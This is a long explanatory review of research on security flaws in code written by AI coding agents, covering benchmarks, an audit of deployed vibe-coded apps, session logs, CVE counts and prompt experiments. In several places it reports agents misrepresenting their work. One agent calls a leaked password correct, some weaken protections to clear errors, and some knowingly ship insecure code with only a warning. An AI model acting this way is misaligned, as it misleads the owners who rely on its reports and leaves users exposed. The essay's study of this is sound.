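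Kimi-K3 read 11 other files in the project, wrote the import code with the default reader, and compiled it. It then wrote its own tests, found that the code would report a damaged archive as a successful import, and fixed the problem. All 33 of its final checks passed, as did all 14 hidden functional tests, but the code failed all four security tests. Three of the uploaded files created new files on the server, and the fourth made the server contact a machine run by the testers.

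Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe reader and passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, which tested carefully for damaged input but apparently never considered malicious input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code didn't compile. No plausible owner of this application would want a settings file to run code on the server, so allowing it is a general defect even though the description doesn't mention it.

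The information-exposure family includes a task from syft, a tool that lists the components of software. Users often publish these lists. The agents had to write a nine-line definition for two settings, one of which holds a signing key's password. All six agents copied the style of the neighbouring definitions, which made syft print the password in its detailed log and include it in the published list. Fable 5 confirmed that the settings appeared there and reported this as correct.

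This doesn't fit the explanation about missing policies very well. Keeping passwords out of published files is at least a customary requirement, and an engineer who noticed that the value was a password wouldn't have to ask the owner. There is no mention in the agents' records that it was a password, so the agents seem to have missed a fact available to them rather than a policy that only the owner knew.

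The policy is less clear in a task from LocalAI, which runs AI models on a user's own machines. Users can install a model by giving an address, and an address that begins with file:// makes the server read its own disk. All six agents' code let it read any file. The repair restricts it to the models folder. One test requests the server's list of accounts, which hardly any owner would let a remote user read. Another uses a shortcut that leads from the models folder to elsewhere on the disk. An administrator who keeps large models on a second drive might have created such a shortcut on purpose. Because code must pass every test, an agent that blocked the first attack but allowed the shortcut would fail, just as one that allowed both would.

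### How closely the tasks resemble informal requests

The office manager's request is ten words long. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the instructions for filling in missing functions are about 250 lines long and cover inputs, outputs, errors, side effects and the order of operations. The SecureVibeBench descriptions average about 200 words.

A one-sentence request that doesn't mention security leaves out most other things too, and the reader expects to fill them in. But when a 250-line description specifies every error message and no protections, a reader might reasonably conclude that the author has thought of everything. Kimi-K3 behaved this way, treating whatever the description left out as unnecessary. An agent might therefore add more protections for a short request than for a long one, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

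A short request also leaves the agent free to choose the design. Comparing the three task sizes gives a hint of how this matters, because the largest tasks have the least detailed descriptions. From the smallest tasks to the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate rose from 20.0% to 30.7%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. The paper's text describes rates as flat or rising for every model, but its figures show a fall for three of the six.

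Existing projects contain clues that a new application lacks. An agent working on an established invoice system could see that other pages check who owns an invoice before displaying it, while an agent starting from the manager's sentence would have to design the access checks itself. Clues can also mislead, as in the syft case, where copying the surrounding code leaked the password.

The agents also could not ask anyone questions, because Wu and colleagues switched off the interactive tools. This resembles vibe coding by a user who gives an instruction and walks away, but it removes the simplest way to find out what the owner's policy is. An agent that would have asked whether outsiders may open a record gets no credit for that and has to guess.

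### Would a competent engineer have known?

The obvious reply is that professionals don't need to be told these things. An engineer who builds a file importer should know that strangers will send it hostile files, so it is fair to judge an agent by the same standard. If so, the repair is what the original developers should have written, not an arbitrary policy.

This reply holds for most of the memory, path, injection and deserialization tasks. The protections they need rarely depend on who owns the program, and published standards require many of them. These four families account for 95 of the 150 vulnerabilities. Their average joint pass rate, weighted by the number of vulnerabilities, is about 26.3%, compared with 12.6% for the other four. Even if an evaluator threw out every family in which the policy might be in doubt, the agents would still have failed nearly three-quarters of the remaining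 tasks, so unguessable policies can't be the main reason for the low scores.

The reply works for some access-control tasks but not others. Four of the vulnerabilities in this family let a malicious website make a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Web developers usually guard against this. In seven others, changing an identifier gives someone access to another user's data, as with the numbered invoices. An engineer can infer the rule if the project already treats records as private. In the ten cases of missing or incorrect authorisation, even a competent engineer would need to be told who was allowed to do what.

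Input limits, like the limit on unpacking archives, are set partly by custom and partly by the owner. Information exposure covers passwords, which any engineer would hide, but it could also cover a customer list, which one company keeps secret and another publishes. For server-side requests, it is usually safe to assume that access to the server's own files should be blocked, but the list of permitted outside addresses depends on the business.

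The historical record supports the reply less than one might expect. In each of these tasks, the developers of a real project wrote the vulnerable code, and many of them were surely competent. They accepted the repair once someone pointed out the flaw, which is evidence that the protection was appropriate for their project, but not that most engineers would have thought of it unprompted. Researchers could test that by giving the same descriptions to experienced engineers, but none of these benchmarks includes such a test.

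A joint pass rate also doesn't distinguish failures in which a model couldn't provide a protection from those in which it could have but didn't guess that the task required it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* calls the second kind "specification failure". Some of the failures here were of that kind, since when Wu and colleagues retested four agents with one added sentence about security, the joint pass rates of three rose by at least 15 percentage points.

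### Changing the mix of tasks

Like Veracode's average, the overall rate depends on the mix of weaknesses, even if every verdict is sound. An evaluator can estimate the rate for a different mix by reweighting. If *w_f* is the share of tasks in family *f*, and *r_f* is the joint pass rate measured for that family, then

R = Σ *w_f* × *r_f*, where the shares *w_f* add up to 1.

This gives the pooled rate of about 21.3% with the benchmark's own shares. A web application with user accounts, such as the invoice system, might have half its openings in access control, a quarter in injection and a quarter in information exposure. A library that reads images and unpacks archives might have 60% in memory safety and 40% in path handling.

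| Mix of tasks | Calculation | Estimated joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web application | 0.5 × 18.3 + 0.25 × 23.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 | 15.3% |
| File-handling library | 0.6 × 34.3 + 0.4 × 24.3 | 30.3% |

The second estimate is about twice the first, although the agents and all the underlying results are the same. The mix can also change which agent looks best. When the same calculation is applied to individual agents, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Fable 5 by about 20% to 17% on the web mix, but Fable 5 leads by about 37% to 30% on the file-handling mix. The two are almost tied on overall score, so someone who used that score to choose an agent would miss this difference.

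The formula assumes that the rate for each family carries over to the new setting. That is doubtful even within the benchmark. In the injection family, agents passed 34.7% of the tasks in which a user's text could become an operating-system command, but only 4.9% of those in which it could become program code. The estimate would rise to about 18% if all the injection tasks in the web mix were of the first type, and fall to about 11% if they were all of the second.

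The formula also treats each opening as a separate task. An invoice application has many openings, so the chance that the whole application is secure could be far below 15.3%, depending on how much the flaws cluster, as with the scanner rates.

Reweighting also can't change the policy that a rate was measured against. The 18.3% for access control is the share of tasks on which the agents' code worked and enforced rules that particular maintainers had chosen. If another owner wanted to let outsiders open records that those maintainers kept private, the evaluator would need to measure *r_f* again with tests for that owner's policy, because changing *w_f* wouldn't correct the estimate.

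## Auditing agent-written software in real use

Researchers select benchmark tasks because each one gives the agent a chance to introduce a security flaw. To learn how often flaws occur in ordinary projects, they have to examine software that somebody wanted, built with an agent and put online. Such software doesn't come with security tests, and the request that led to it is usually missing too.

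### From 74,800 projects to 1,186 vulnerabilities

Deng, Fan and Meng report a large audit of this kind in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub for the settings folder that Claude Code creates and for a label that Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, puts in its web pages. They found 74,800 projects and dropped those that were tiny, enormous or poorly documented. Of the rest, they kept only projects in which an agent had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code.

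That left 9,041 applications, including 8,695 web applications. The researchers found 984 of the web applications running online and randomly picked 200 of those to audit. The 90% rule shows who wrote the code, but not whether anyone read it. Half of the 9,041 projects went from first commit to last in under nine days, so careful review was probably rare.

Each of the 200 applications went through four automated audits. GitHub Copilot (running GPT-5.3-Codex) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) each audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time.

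| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Warnings in the 800 audit reports | 11,150 |
| Distinct candidates in code that an agent had written | 2,125 |
| Candidates that another AI agent considered exploitable | 1,287 |
| Candidates that two of the researchers both considered exploitable | 1,186 |

Most of the first drop came from merging duplicates. To check the remaining candidates, the AI agent traced whether an outsider's input could reach the suspicious code and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. The two researchers then inspected the code and the site themselves. These checks removed 44% of the distinct candidates, so an audit that relied on the agents' warnings alone, even after merging duplicates, would have overstated the total by about 80%.

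Two outside security experts also examined 20 of the applications without seeing the automated audits' results, and found nothing the audits had missed. Deng, Fan and Meng conclude that the miss rate is below 15%. But that limit applies to the share of applications in which such experts would find something new, not the share of flaws missed. It also can't account for flaws that both people and agents overlook.

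The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%). They rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high severity. Broken access control was the largest group, with 339 vulnerabilities across 64% of the applications. Injection flaws affected 54% of the applications, and authentication failures affected 51.5%.

The paper gives OWASP's figure for broken access control in applications generally, 3.74%, beside its own figure of 64%. The two are not directly comparable because the datasets cover different software and used different detection methods. The researchers say the OWASP figures are for reference only.

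### Causes inferred without the requests

Deng and colleagues also sorted the vulnerabilities by cause.

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the request didn't state | 55.5% |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent took an insecure shortcut to get a working demonstration | 14.7% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some parts of the program but not others | 9.3% |
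| Function-fix side effects | The agent weakened a protection to get rid of an error | 8.4% |
| User-dependent security | The program is safe only if the user takes a further step | 6.1% |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent postponed a protection and never added it | 4.2% |
| Hallucination | The protection relies on something that doesn't exist | 1.1% |
| Insecure instructions | The instructions called for something unsafe | 0.8% |

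In one example of a hidden rule, an application inserted another service's response into a web page without first making the text harmless, so the response could carry a malicious script. The missing step has no visible effect in normal use.

The definition of this category refers to the user's request, but the researchers didn't work from the requests. For each vulnerability, two of them read the faulty code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments, and wrote down how they thought it had arisen. They then merged these labels into the eight causes. Their initial labels agreed well (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two readers can draw similar conclusions from the same evidence and both be wrong.

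Suppose an application stores passwords as plain text. The user may never have mentioned password storage, may have asked for hashing and been ignored, or may have wanted readable passwords so that staff could look them up. The code could be identical in all three cases, but only the first involves a hidden rule, and in the third the user gave an insecure instruction. The audit found only nine vulnerabilities caused by insecure instructions, and the researchers explain that they could detect such an instruction only if it survived in the project. One that survived, in an instruction file, told the agent to protect an OpenAI access key with a Caesar cipher, a letter-shifting method that anyone can undo.

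The 55.5% is therefore good evidence that protections were missing, but weaker evidence that the requests hadn't mentioned them. It can't establish that mentioning them would have prevented the flaws. That requires an experiment, which the same researchers ran by having agents redo 70 of the tasks under different conditions.

They also group hidden rules under "knowledge defects", although a missing protection doesn't prove a lack of knowledge. In the 2017 experiment, most of the students who stored passwords in plain text understood hashing.

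Some of the smaller categories have firmer evidence. In one application, the sign-in code looks up a user by email address and logs them in without checking the password. A comment in the code shows that the check was meant to be added once the database had a password field.

### Records of real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the data the audit lacked. Its September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, including more than 229,000 user messages, from over 700 public projects. The developers chose to install a tool from the company Entire that records sessions and tracks whether a person or an agent wrote each line.

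To compare security, the researchers ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in files the commit had changed. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 added lines, about 3.8 times the rate of 0.12 for commits written entirely by people. Commits that mixed human and agent code introduced 0.15.

"Vibe coding" here means that an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, whether or not anyone reviewed them. Users objected to or corrected the agent's work after roughly 46% of their messages, both in vibe-coding sessions and in others, which means that many of them were watching what it did.

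The agents asked for clarification far less often than users objected. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, where a turn is a user's message and the work that follows. Many messages need no clarification, since users also ask agents to explain code or save changes. When users wanted code written, agents asked in 6.8% of turns. These figures cover questions on any subject, so questions about who may see which data are at most that common. An agent that behaved this way would most likely decide, without asking the office manager, whether outsiders can open invoices.

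### What the 3.8 times figure compares

Baumann and colleagues don't adjust their comparison of warnings for the task, the user or the project, although they do adjust their comparison of costs for the type of request and project. People don't divide work with agents at random. According to *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation and code that connects other components, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. In a vibe-coded project, the agent writes the login page and the server settings too. The agent may also be working for someone whose own code would have been just as insecure. About 16% of the sessions come from a single project, Entire's own.

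A third of the new warnings came from one Semgrep rule about GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests. A project can refer to another developer's job by a label such as "v4", and whoever controls the label can later point it at malicious code. Naming an exact version prevents this. The precaution is sensible, but it concerns how a project is built and tested rather than how the finished application handles untrusted users. Setting up a new project can add several references by label at once, so if vibe coders start more new projects, they will get more of these warnings even if their applications are equally safe. The published breakdown by rule combines all three kinds of commit, so it doesn't show how much of the difference this explains.

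Differences in commit size may also distort these rates. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure is an average over all added lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the lines, even allowing for rounding. Vibe coding made up 41% of sessions, so the other commits must then have been much larger. Very large commits may contain copied libraries, generated files or data, which add many lines and few warnings. The audit of deployed applications illustrates how strongly size can affect a rate per line. Agents wrote almost all of the code in these applications, but those of up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, while those of more than 20,000 had 0.22. This nearly fourfold difference is about as large as the one between vibe coding and human coding in SWE-chat.

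*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which uses a closer human baseline, suggests the opposite. Kraishan compared agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, with human ones from the same seven months, ending in July 2025. The human pull requests came from 810 projects that had also received pull requests from agents. Kraishan searched the added code for eight kinds of risky pattern and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

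This evidence is also inconclusive. Only 29% of the agents' pull requests came from those 810 projects, and people may have given agents simpler, better-specified tasks. Claude Code had the highest rate of any agent, 9.5%, but its typical pull request was also five to eight times as long as the other agents'. The eight patterns don't include missing access checks, the largest group in the audit.

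The rules a study applies can affect the rate it measures more than who wrote the code. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala) drew on the same public dataset of agents' pull requests as Kraishan but flagged 38.9% of those it examined. It examined only high-risk files, such as scripts and settings for automated jobs, and 82.3% of the problems it flagged were supply-chain settings, mostly changeable labels and unspecified versions.

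Their study also shows that an agent's pull request may contain human code. Of the 74 working passwords and keys they found exposed in these pull requests, people had added 67.6%. Mistaking AI-written code for human code is probably common too, because AI-written code often carries no obvious label. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined two ways of recognising Claude Code's work and found 850,157 commits. Searching only for commits under Claude's own account would have found 3.3% of them. A "human" group that relies on such a search could contain a lot of AI-written code, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

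### Counting public vulnerabilities

Another approach is to start with known vulnerabilities and trace who or what wrote the faulty code. By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's public list, *Vibe Security Radar*, contained 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI-written code, found by searching 46,831 public security advisories.

Vibe Security Radar describes a method that starts from the commit that repaired a vulnerability. Software identifies the lines that the repair changed and finds the earlier commits that introduced them. It then searches those commits for signs of an AI tool, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. Finally, a language model examines the repair and judges whether the AI-labelled commit caused the vulnerability. The method therefore needs a visible AI label and a public repair, which only 24% of the advisories had.

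The monthly count rose quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. But the expected count *C* depends on four things:

*C* = *N* × *p* × *d* × *a*

Here *N* is the number of AI-written commits, *p* is the average number of vulnerabilities per commit, *d* is the share of those vulnerabilities that somebody finds, discloses and publicly fixes, and *a* is the share of these that still carry a recognisable AI label. Only *p* measures how secure the code is. If *N* doubled and *d* and *a* each rose by 70%, the count would rise almost sixfold with no change in *p*, matching the increase from January to March.

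Some of these quantities have changed over time. Khosravani and Mockus found that identifiable agent commits rose from about 75,000 a month in December 2024 to 320,000 by the middle of 2025. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* shows that the monthly number of published CVEs of all origins has also risen since 2017, and faster since October 2022. Some of these entries are fake, and Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, describes a project that published 55 vulnerabilities, 54 of them invented by AI, which still reached the US government's database. The Radar's requirement of a repair should exclude many such entries, but they inflate the overall totals.

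Dividing 78 by 46,831 (about 0.17%) doesn't give the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the Radar, calls an earlier count of 74 a lower bound and says it shouldn't be read as a ratio. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. It appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but most of the AI labels are gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Those cases still made up more than a quarter of the 74. The counts are also unreliable for comparing tools. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, and Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

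The Radar has one advantage over the audit, which is that its cases come with a public repair. As in the benchmarks built from past repairs, this is evidence that somebody responsible for the software wanted different behaviour. Such evidence exists mainly for widely used software. If the office manager's application leaked invoices, the leak would probably never receive a CVE number. A single CVE number can also cover many applications. Deng and colleagues cite one for weak database access rules behind sites that Lovable generated.

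### When access counts as broken

The audit's reviewers used the code and the live site to test whether an attack would work, but they didn't have the owner's account of who was supposed to have access. An auditor in that position has to look for other evidence of an access rule. The strength of that evidence varies across the invoice application and some cases from the audit and the Radar.

| What the software allows | Evidence of an access rule | Verdict |
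|---|---|---|
| A visitor can log in as someone else without the password | A login page, and a comment saying the check is still to come | Insecure |
| A visitor without an account can become administrator of MyTube | The software has a separate administrator role | Insecure |
| A stranger can get past OpenClaw's list of permitted users by copying a permitted ID into a display name | The owner's own list | Insecure |
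| Anyone can use 11 older functions, though newer ones require a key | The check on the newer functions | Undetermined unless other evidence settles it |
| Anyone with a long random link can open an invoice | None | Undetermined |

In the first three cases, the software already has a rule about who may enter but fails to enforce it, which hardly any owner could want. The kind of data can also show whether the owner meant to make it public. The audit found a healthcare provider's site that exposed a large amount of customer information, and an auditor doesn't have to ask whether the provider intended this.

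Deng and colleagues count the fourth case as a flaw. The agent added the key check only to a newer group of functions, leaving out older ones such as extracting frames from video and transcribing speech. It may well have forgotten the older functions. But services often require a key from outside developers while leaving the functions behind their own web page open to visitors. The code in the paper fits both explanations. The owner would know whether visitors were meant to use the transcription function or were running up the owner's bill without permission.

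A sceptic about unstated access rules could set aside every access-control finding, and 847 vulnerabilities would remain. The sceptic should still accept that at least 54% of the applications were vulnerable, because that share had an injection flaw, and hardly any owner wants a visitor's text to run as a command. The figure could be as high as 91%, depending on how many of the other findings the owners would recognise as flaws. Some of those findings are at most departures from custom, such as the 64 failures to keep proper security logs, more than half of which the reviewers themselves rated low in severity.

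The Radar also contains a vulnerability whose importance depends on the attacker's access. An entry for the encryption library wolfSSL describes how someone with physical access to a device could disturb its processor to obtain secret keys. That matters for a payment terminal in a shop, but much less for a server in a locked room.

### What a comparison with human developers would need

Deng, Fan and Meng audited no human-written applications. Their results still support a warning about the applications they examined, because exposed customer records are just as serious a problem for an owner if other websites have the same flaws. But without a matched comparison group, we can't tell from the 91% whether agents write less secure applications than people do, or how many of the flaws the owners would have avoided by hiring a developer.

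Comparing agents with human developers would take more than an audit of 200 human-written websites, because many of those sites would be older and larger, with years of repairs and trained developers in charge. A fairer test would give the same short requests to agents and hired developers, then have auditors examine the results without knowing who wrote which. The freelancer experiments did something similar, but they covered only a single registration page, not a whole application.

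Even this design would need the owners' answers. If auditors applied one assumed access rule to both groups, its errors would not cancel out when the developers had asked their clients what they wanted and the agents had not. For example, a developer might learn that the accountant needs to open invoices without logging in, and build the application accordingly. An auditor who assumed that only team members should have access would mark the developer down for following the owner's policy, and give full marks to an agent that had assumed the same rule as the auditor.

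## Experiments that change what the agent is told

The audit of deployed applications couldn't establish that missing instructions had caused the flaws, because the original requests were gone. An experiment can test this by giving an agent the same task twice and changing only the instructions. Human developers stored passwords securely far more often when the task asked them to. If agents respond the same way, a vulnerability rate measured on requests that don't mention security partly reflects how agents interpret that omission, and adding a few words to the prompt could change the rate a lot.

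### One added sentence

Wu and colleagues reran four of their six agents on the 450 tasks of the Last Secure Code Benchmark. This time they added one sentence to every task, asking for code that meets the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The descriptions and the hidden tests stayed the same.

| Model | Joint pass rate without the sentence | Joint pass rate with it | Change in functional pass rate |
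|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 111 tasks without the added sentence and 208 with it. The sentence names no attack or protection, so it can't have taught the model anything about secure programming, and the model must already have known enough to pass those 208 tasks.

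More than half the tasks still failed, and Wu and colleagues conclude that current models lack secure-coding knowledge even when reminded. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits this explanation best. Security experts who reviewed 20 of its failures found gaps in the basics that a reminder can't fill, such as validation that doesn't validate anything.

The other three models' results are harder to explain this way. With the reminder, their joint pass rates reached about 50% for deserialization, path handling and memory safety, but stayed near the bottom for information exposure and server-side request forgery. Yet the protections in those last two families can be very easy to write. The repair for the password leak in syft changes two labels, and the LocalAI repair adds a single check on where a file is. Wu and colleagues say the hard part of the syft repair is knowing that it is needed.

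The alternative explanation is that the agent doesn't know the owner's policy, such as which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse, and can't learn it from a request to be secure. This explanation fits LocalAI better than syft, where the agents apparently overlooked a password that hardly any owner would want published. So the remaining failures probably have at least three causes: the agent can't write the protection, doesn't know the owner's policy, or doesn't notice that an obvious policy applies.

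A third version of each task, with the missing rule written out, would help separate these causes. If an agent passes once the prompt says not to print the password, it already had the skill. Wu and colleagues didn't run this version. They also didn't repeat the tasks with Kimi-K3, which treats anything a description leaves out as unnecessary and might have improved the most if told otherwise.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, provide some evidence about whether agents notice unstated security requirements. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a much less secure model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks where both wrote working code. They marked each run in which the agent planned, wrote or tested a protection relevant to the hidden flaw. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for such a protection. They then trained Qwen on several security exercises, including listing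 the unstated security requirements before writing any code.

On 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of weakness absent from the training data, the joint pass rate rose from 7.7% to 19.2% with the best trained version. That suggests the model had lacked a general habit of looking for risks, since facts about particular weaknesses wouldn't have carried over to new types. But the functional pass rate also rose, from 20.5% to 38.5%, so the secure share of working solutions rose less, from about 37% to 50%.

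Older models gained little from security reminders. *Broken by Default* (2026) repeated 50 tasks on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an added instruction to apply security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The average vulnerability rate fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and flaws in memory allocation hardly changed. The use of older models probably explains much of the difference from Wu and colleagues' result, but the oracle may matter too. Like Tihanyi and colleagues' study, this one counted provable errors whether or not an attacker could exploit them, and a request for security doesn't clearly cover errors that can't be exploited.

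### Replaying 70 real mistakes

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng tested what would have prevented the flaws their audit had found. They randomly picked 70 flaws whose circumstances they could reconstruct, covering every cause except hallucination. For each, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and wrote a request for the same functionality. An agent then did the work again, and the researchers checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

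In the baseline condition, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, and received a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Each of the seven other conditions changed one thing. No prompt revealed which flaw the researchers were looking for. The researchers ran each combination three times, for a total of 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
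|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| The prompt says the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| The agent has a set of security-hardening instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| The prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| The prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| The prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

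The phrase "ready for production" worked about as well as a set of security instructions, though it doesn't mention security. Flaws that the audit had attributed to hidden security rules returned in 4 of 66 runs with the phrase, compared with 16 of 66 without it, so the agent must have known most of those rules already. A plausible reason for the effect is that the phrase describes how people will use the program. Strangers can reach a production system, whereas a demonstration might run only on its author's laptop. The phrase therefore rules out some of the policies that a short request leaves open, which makes Π(*r*) smaller without adding any security rules.

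Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled the vulnerability rate. After reading the agents' records, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent followed these prompts more literally and relied less on its own judgment about security. The benchmark's long descriptions had left open whether agents add more protections when the request is short, and on these tasks they did.

The higher rate may, however, come from specific instructions in the detailed prompts. The researchers wrote these prompts knowing how the original applications worked, and technical detail can lead to a flaw without mentioning it, as an instruction to keep access tokens in the browser's storage would. Flaws that had originally come from insecure instructions returned in 1 of 12 baseline runs and 7 of 12 runs with detailed prompts, which would be unsurprising if the detailed prompts repeated parts of those instructions.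 A condition with equally long but irrelevant detail would help to show whether the length or the content raised the rate.

Detail can also lower vulnerability rates. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), the rates of all ten models rose as prompts became less well specified. The effect was smaller for tasks involving cryptography and credentials, perhaps because a model can recall a standard pattern for them. Detail could both raise and lower vulnerability rates if a clear account of what a program should do helps an agent reason about it, while instructions on how to build it leave the agent fewer decisions to make.

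In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. Lack of knowledge can't explain these runs, and the true share could be higher, because an agent may recognise a risk without writing it down. Whether a warning is good enough depends on the requirement. An agent can reasonably warn the office manager that anyone with the link can open an invoice, because the manager is entitled to decide whether to allow that. But a login page that doesn't check passwords is defective even if the agent warns about it, and someone who is vibe coding may never read the warning.

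### When identical runs disagree

The three runs of each combination used the same task, project, model and prompt. Even so, in 123 of the 560 combinations (22.0%), the flaw returned in some runs and not in others. If a combination produces the flaw with probability *p*, its three runs disagree with probability

1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

If every combination led to the flaw at the overall rate of 25.8%, repeated runs would have disagreed for about 57% of combinations. The actual figure is much lower, so most combinations must lead to the flaw almost always or almost never, and the outcome is uncertain for only a minority.

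The same formula shows roughly how much a measured rate would vary if the experiment were repeated. The average value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.22 / 3, or about 0.073, so a rate based on *n* independent runs has a standard deviation of √(0.073 / *n*). For 210 runs that is 1.9 percentage points, and for the difference between two conditions it is 2.6. The effects of asking for well-structured code (2.9 points), asking for a review (1.9) and using the stronger model (0.5) could easily be chance. The effects of "ready for production" and detailed instructions are far too large to be chance. This calculation covers only repeated runs on the same 70 flaws, and using a different 70 would add uncertainty.

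Wu and colleagues ran each task once. If their tasks vary as much from run to run, the difference between two of their overall scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The reminder's effect on three of the models is many times larger than that. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of 1.1 points could be noise, and so could the 0.4-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the main results.

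A researcher can manage this variation by averaging over many tasks, but that doesn't help the office manager, who runs the request once. Two managers could type the same ten words into the same agent, and one might get numbered links while the other gets random ones.

### Rules written in advance

A reminder leaves the agent to work out what security requires. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, tested a fixed list of rules instead. Dhuri pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the method of analysis before generating any code. Five current models each wrote code for 50 Python tasks based on work in finance, healthcare and insurance, once from the task description alone and once with a 267-word text containing the rules placed before it.

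The rules are the same for every task. They include storing passwords only as slow, salted hashes, redirecting visitors only to approved addresses, keeping file paths inside the intended folder, and never using binary floating-point numbers for money, because they can't represent most amounts exactly. Nine small programs written for the study checked for nine types of defect and found 148 defects in the code written without the rules and 23 in the code written with them. The two versions had different numbers of defects in 100 of the 250 pairs, and the version with rules had fewer in 95 of those. Bandit, the independent scanner, reported 53 problems of medium or high severity without the rules and 11 with them.

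Dhuri designed both the rules and the nine checkers, which cover the same types of defect. Dhuri also wrote the book that introduced the text and argues for this way of working. Dhuri replies that the overlap is deliberate because the experiment tests whether stating a rule changes the code. That is fair, and the results are good evidence that models follow rules they are given, but they provide no evidence about defects that the rules don't mention.

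The Bandit result is more informative because Bandit's developers had no part in the study. But Bandit checks for some of the same defects, and it missed many real ones in the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues.

Security in the narrow sense was a small part of the improvement. Of the 125 defects that disappeared, 58 involved money and only 11 came from tasks on authentication and access, where the models had done fairly well without help. Sixteen of the 500 programs were cut off in transmission, 14 of them from the group with rules. Most of the checkers treat an unreadable file as clean. Leaving out the affected pairs doesn't change the conclusion for any model, but the published re-analysis covers only the nine checkers, not Bandit.

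A bigger gap is that Dhuri never tested whether the programs worked. This matters because one of the rules is to interpret ambiguous requirements in the strictest way consistent with the task. An agent that followed it might put every invoice behind a login and lock out the accountant, and none of the nine checkers would detect the problem.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* did include functional tests, and fewer programs passed them when the model was given concrete security requirements. Across 28 BaxBench tasks, the share of working programs that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of programs that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18, which implies that the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21. When an agent did the same tasks in two Python frameworks, the number of working programs fell by five in each, and the number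 that were also secure fell from 16 to 15 in one and from 18 to 16 in the other. Some applications had become so restrictive that they refused the inputs the attacks needed. With only 28 tasks, none of the changes in the number of programs that were both working and secure can be distinguished from chance.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes a larger experiment, on 400 whole web applications. A fixed paragraph of requirements based on OWASP's guidance cut the security findings by about a third, with no clear difference between the two coding agents that built the applications. The paper recommends naming the libraries an agent should use as well as the properties they must have, and auditing whatever the agent installs. The experiment counted reported findings, so the usual doubts about counting warnings apply.

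These experiments suggest that agents mostly follow concrete rules but sometimes apply them too broadly. A general list of rules works best where nearly every program needs the same protection. Instructions written before the manager made the request could not include the manager's decision about the accountant.

### Tests given as specifications

A security test is more specific than a rule because it includes a particular attack and the result that counts as failure. Developers can show such tests to a model before it writes code, or run them afterwards and give the model the failures. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tried both on 31 small Python tasks from three benchmarks. They divided each task's tests into a visible set and a hidden set by type of behaviour, so a hidden attack might use a different encoding or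 reach the same weakness by a different route. A program succeeded only if it passed every hidden functional and security test.

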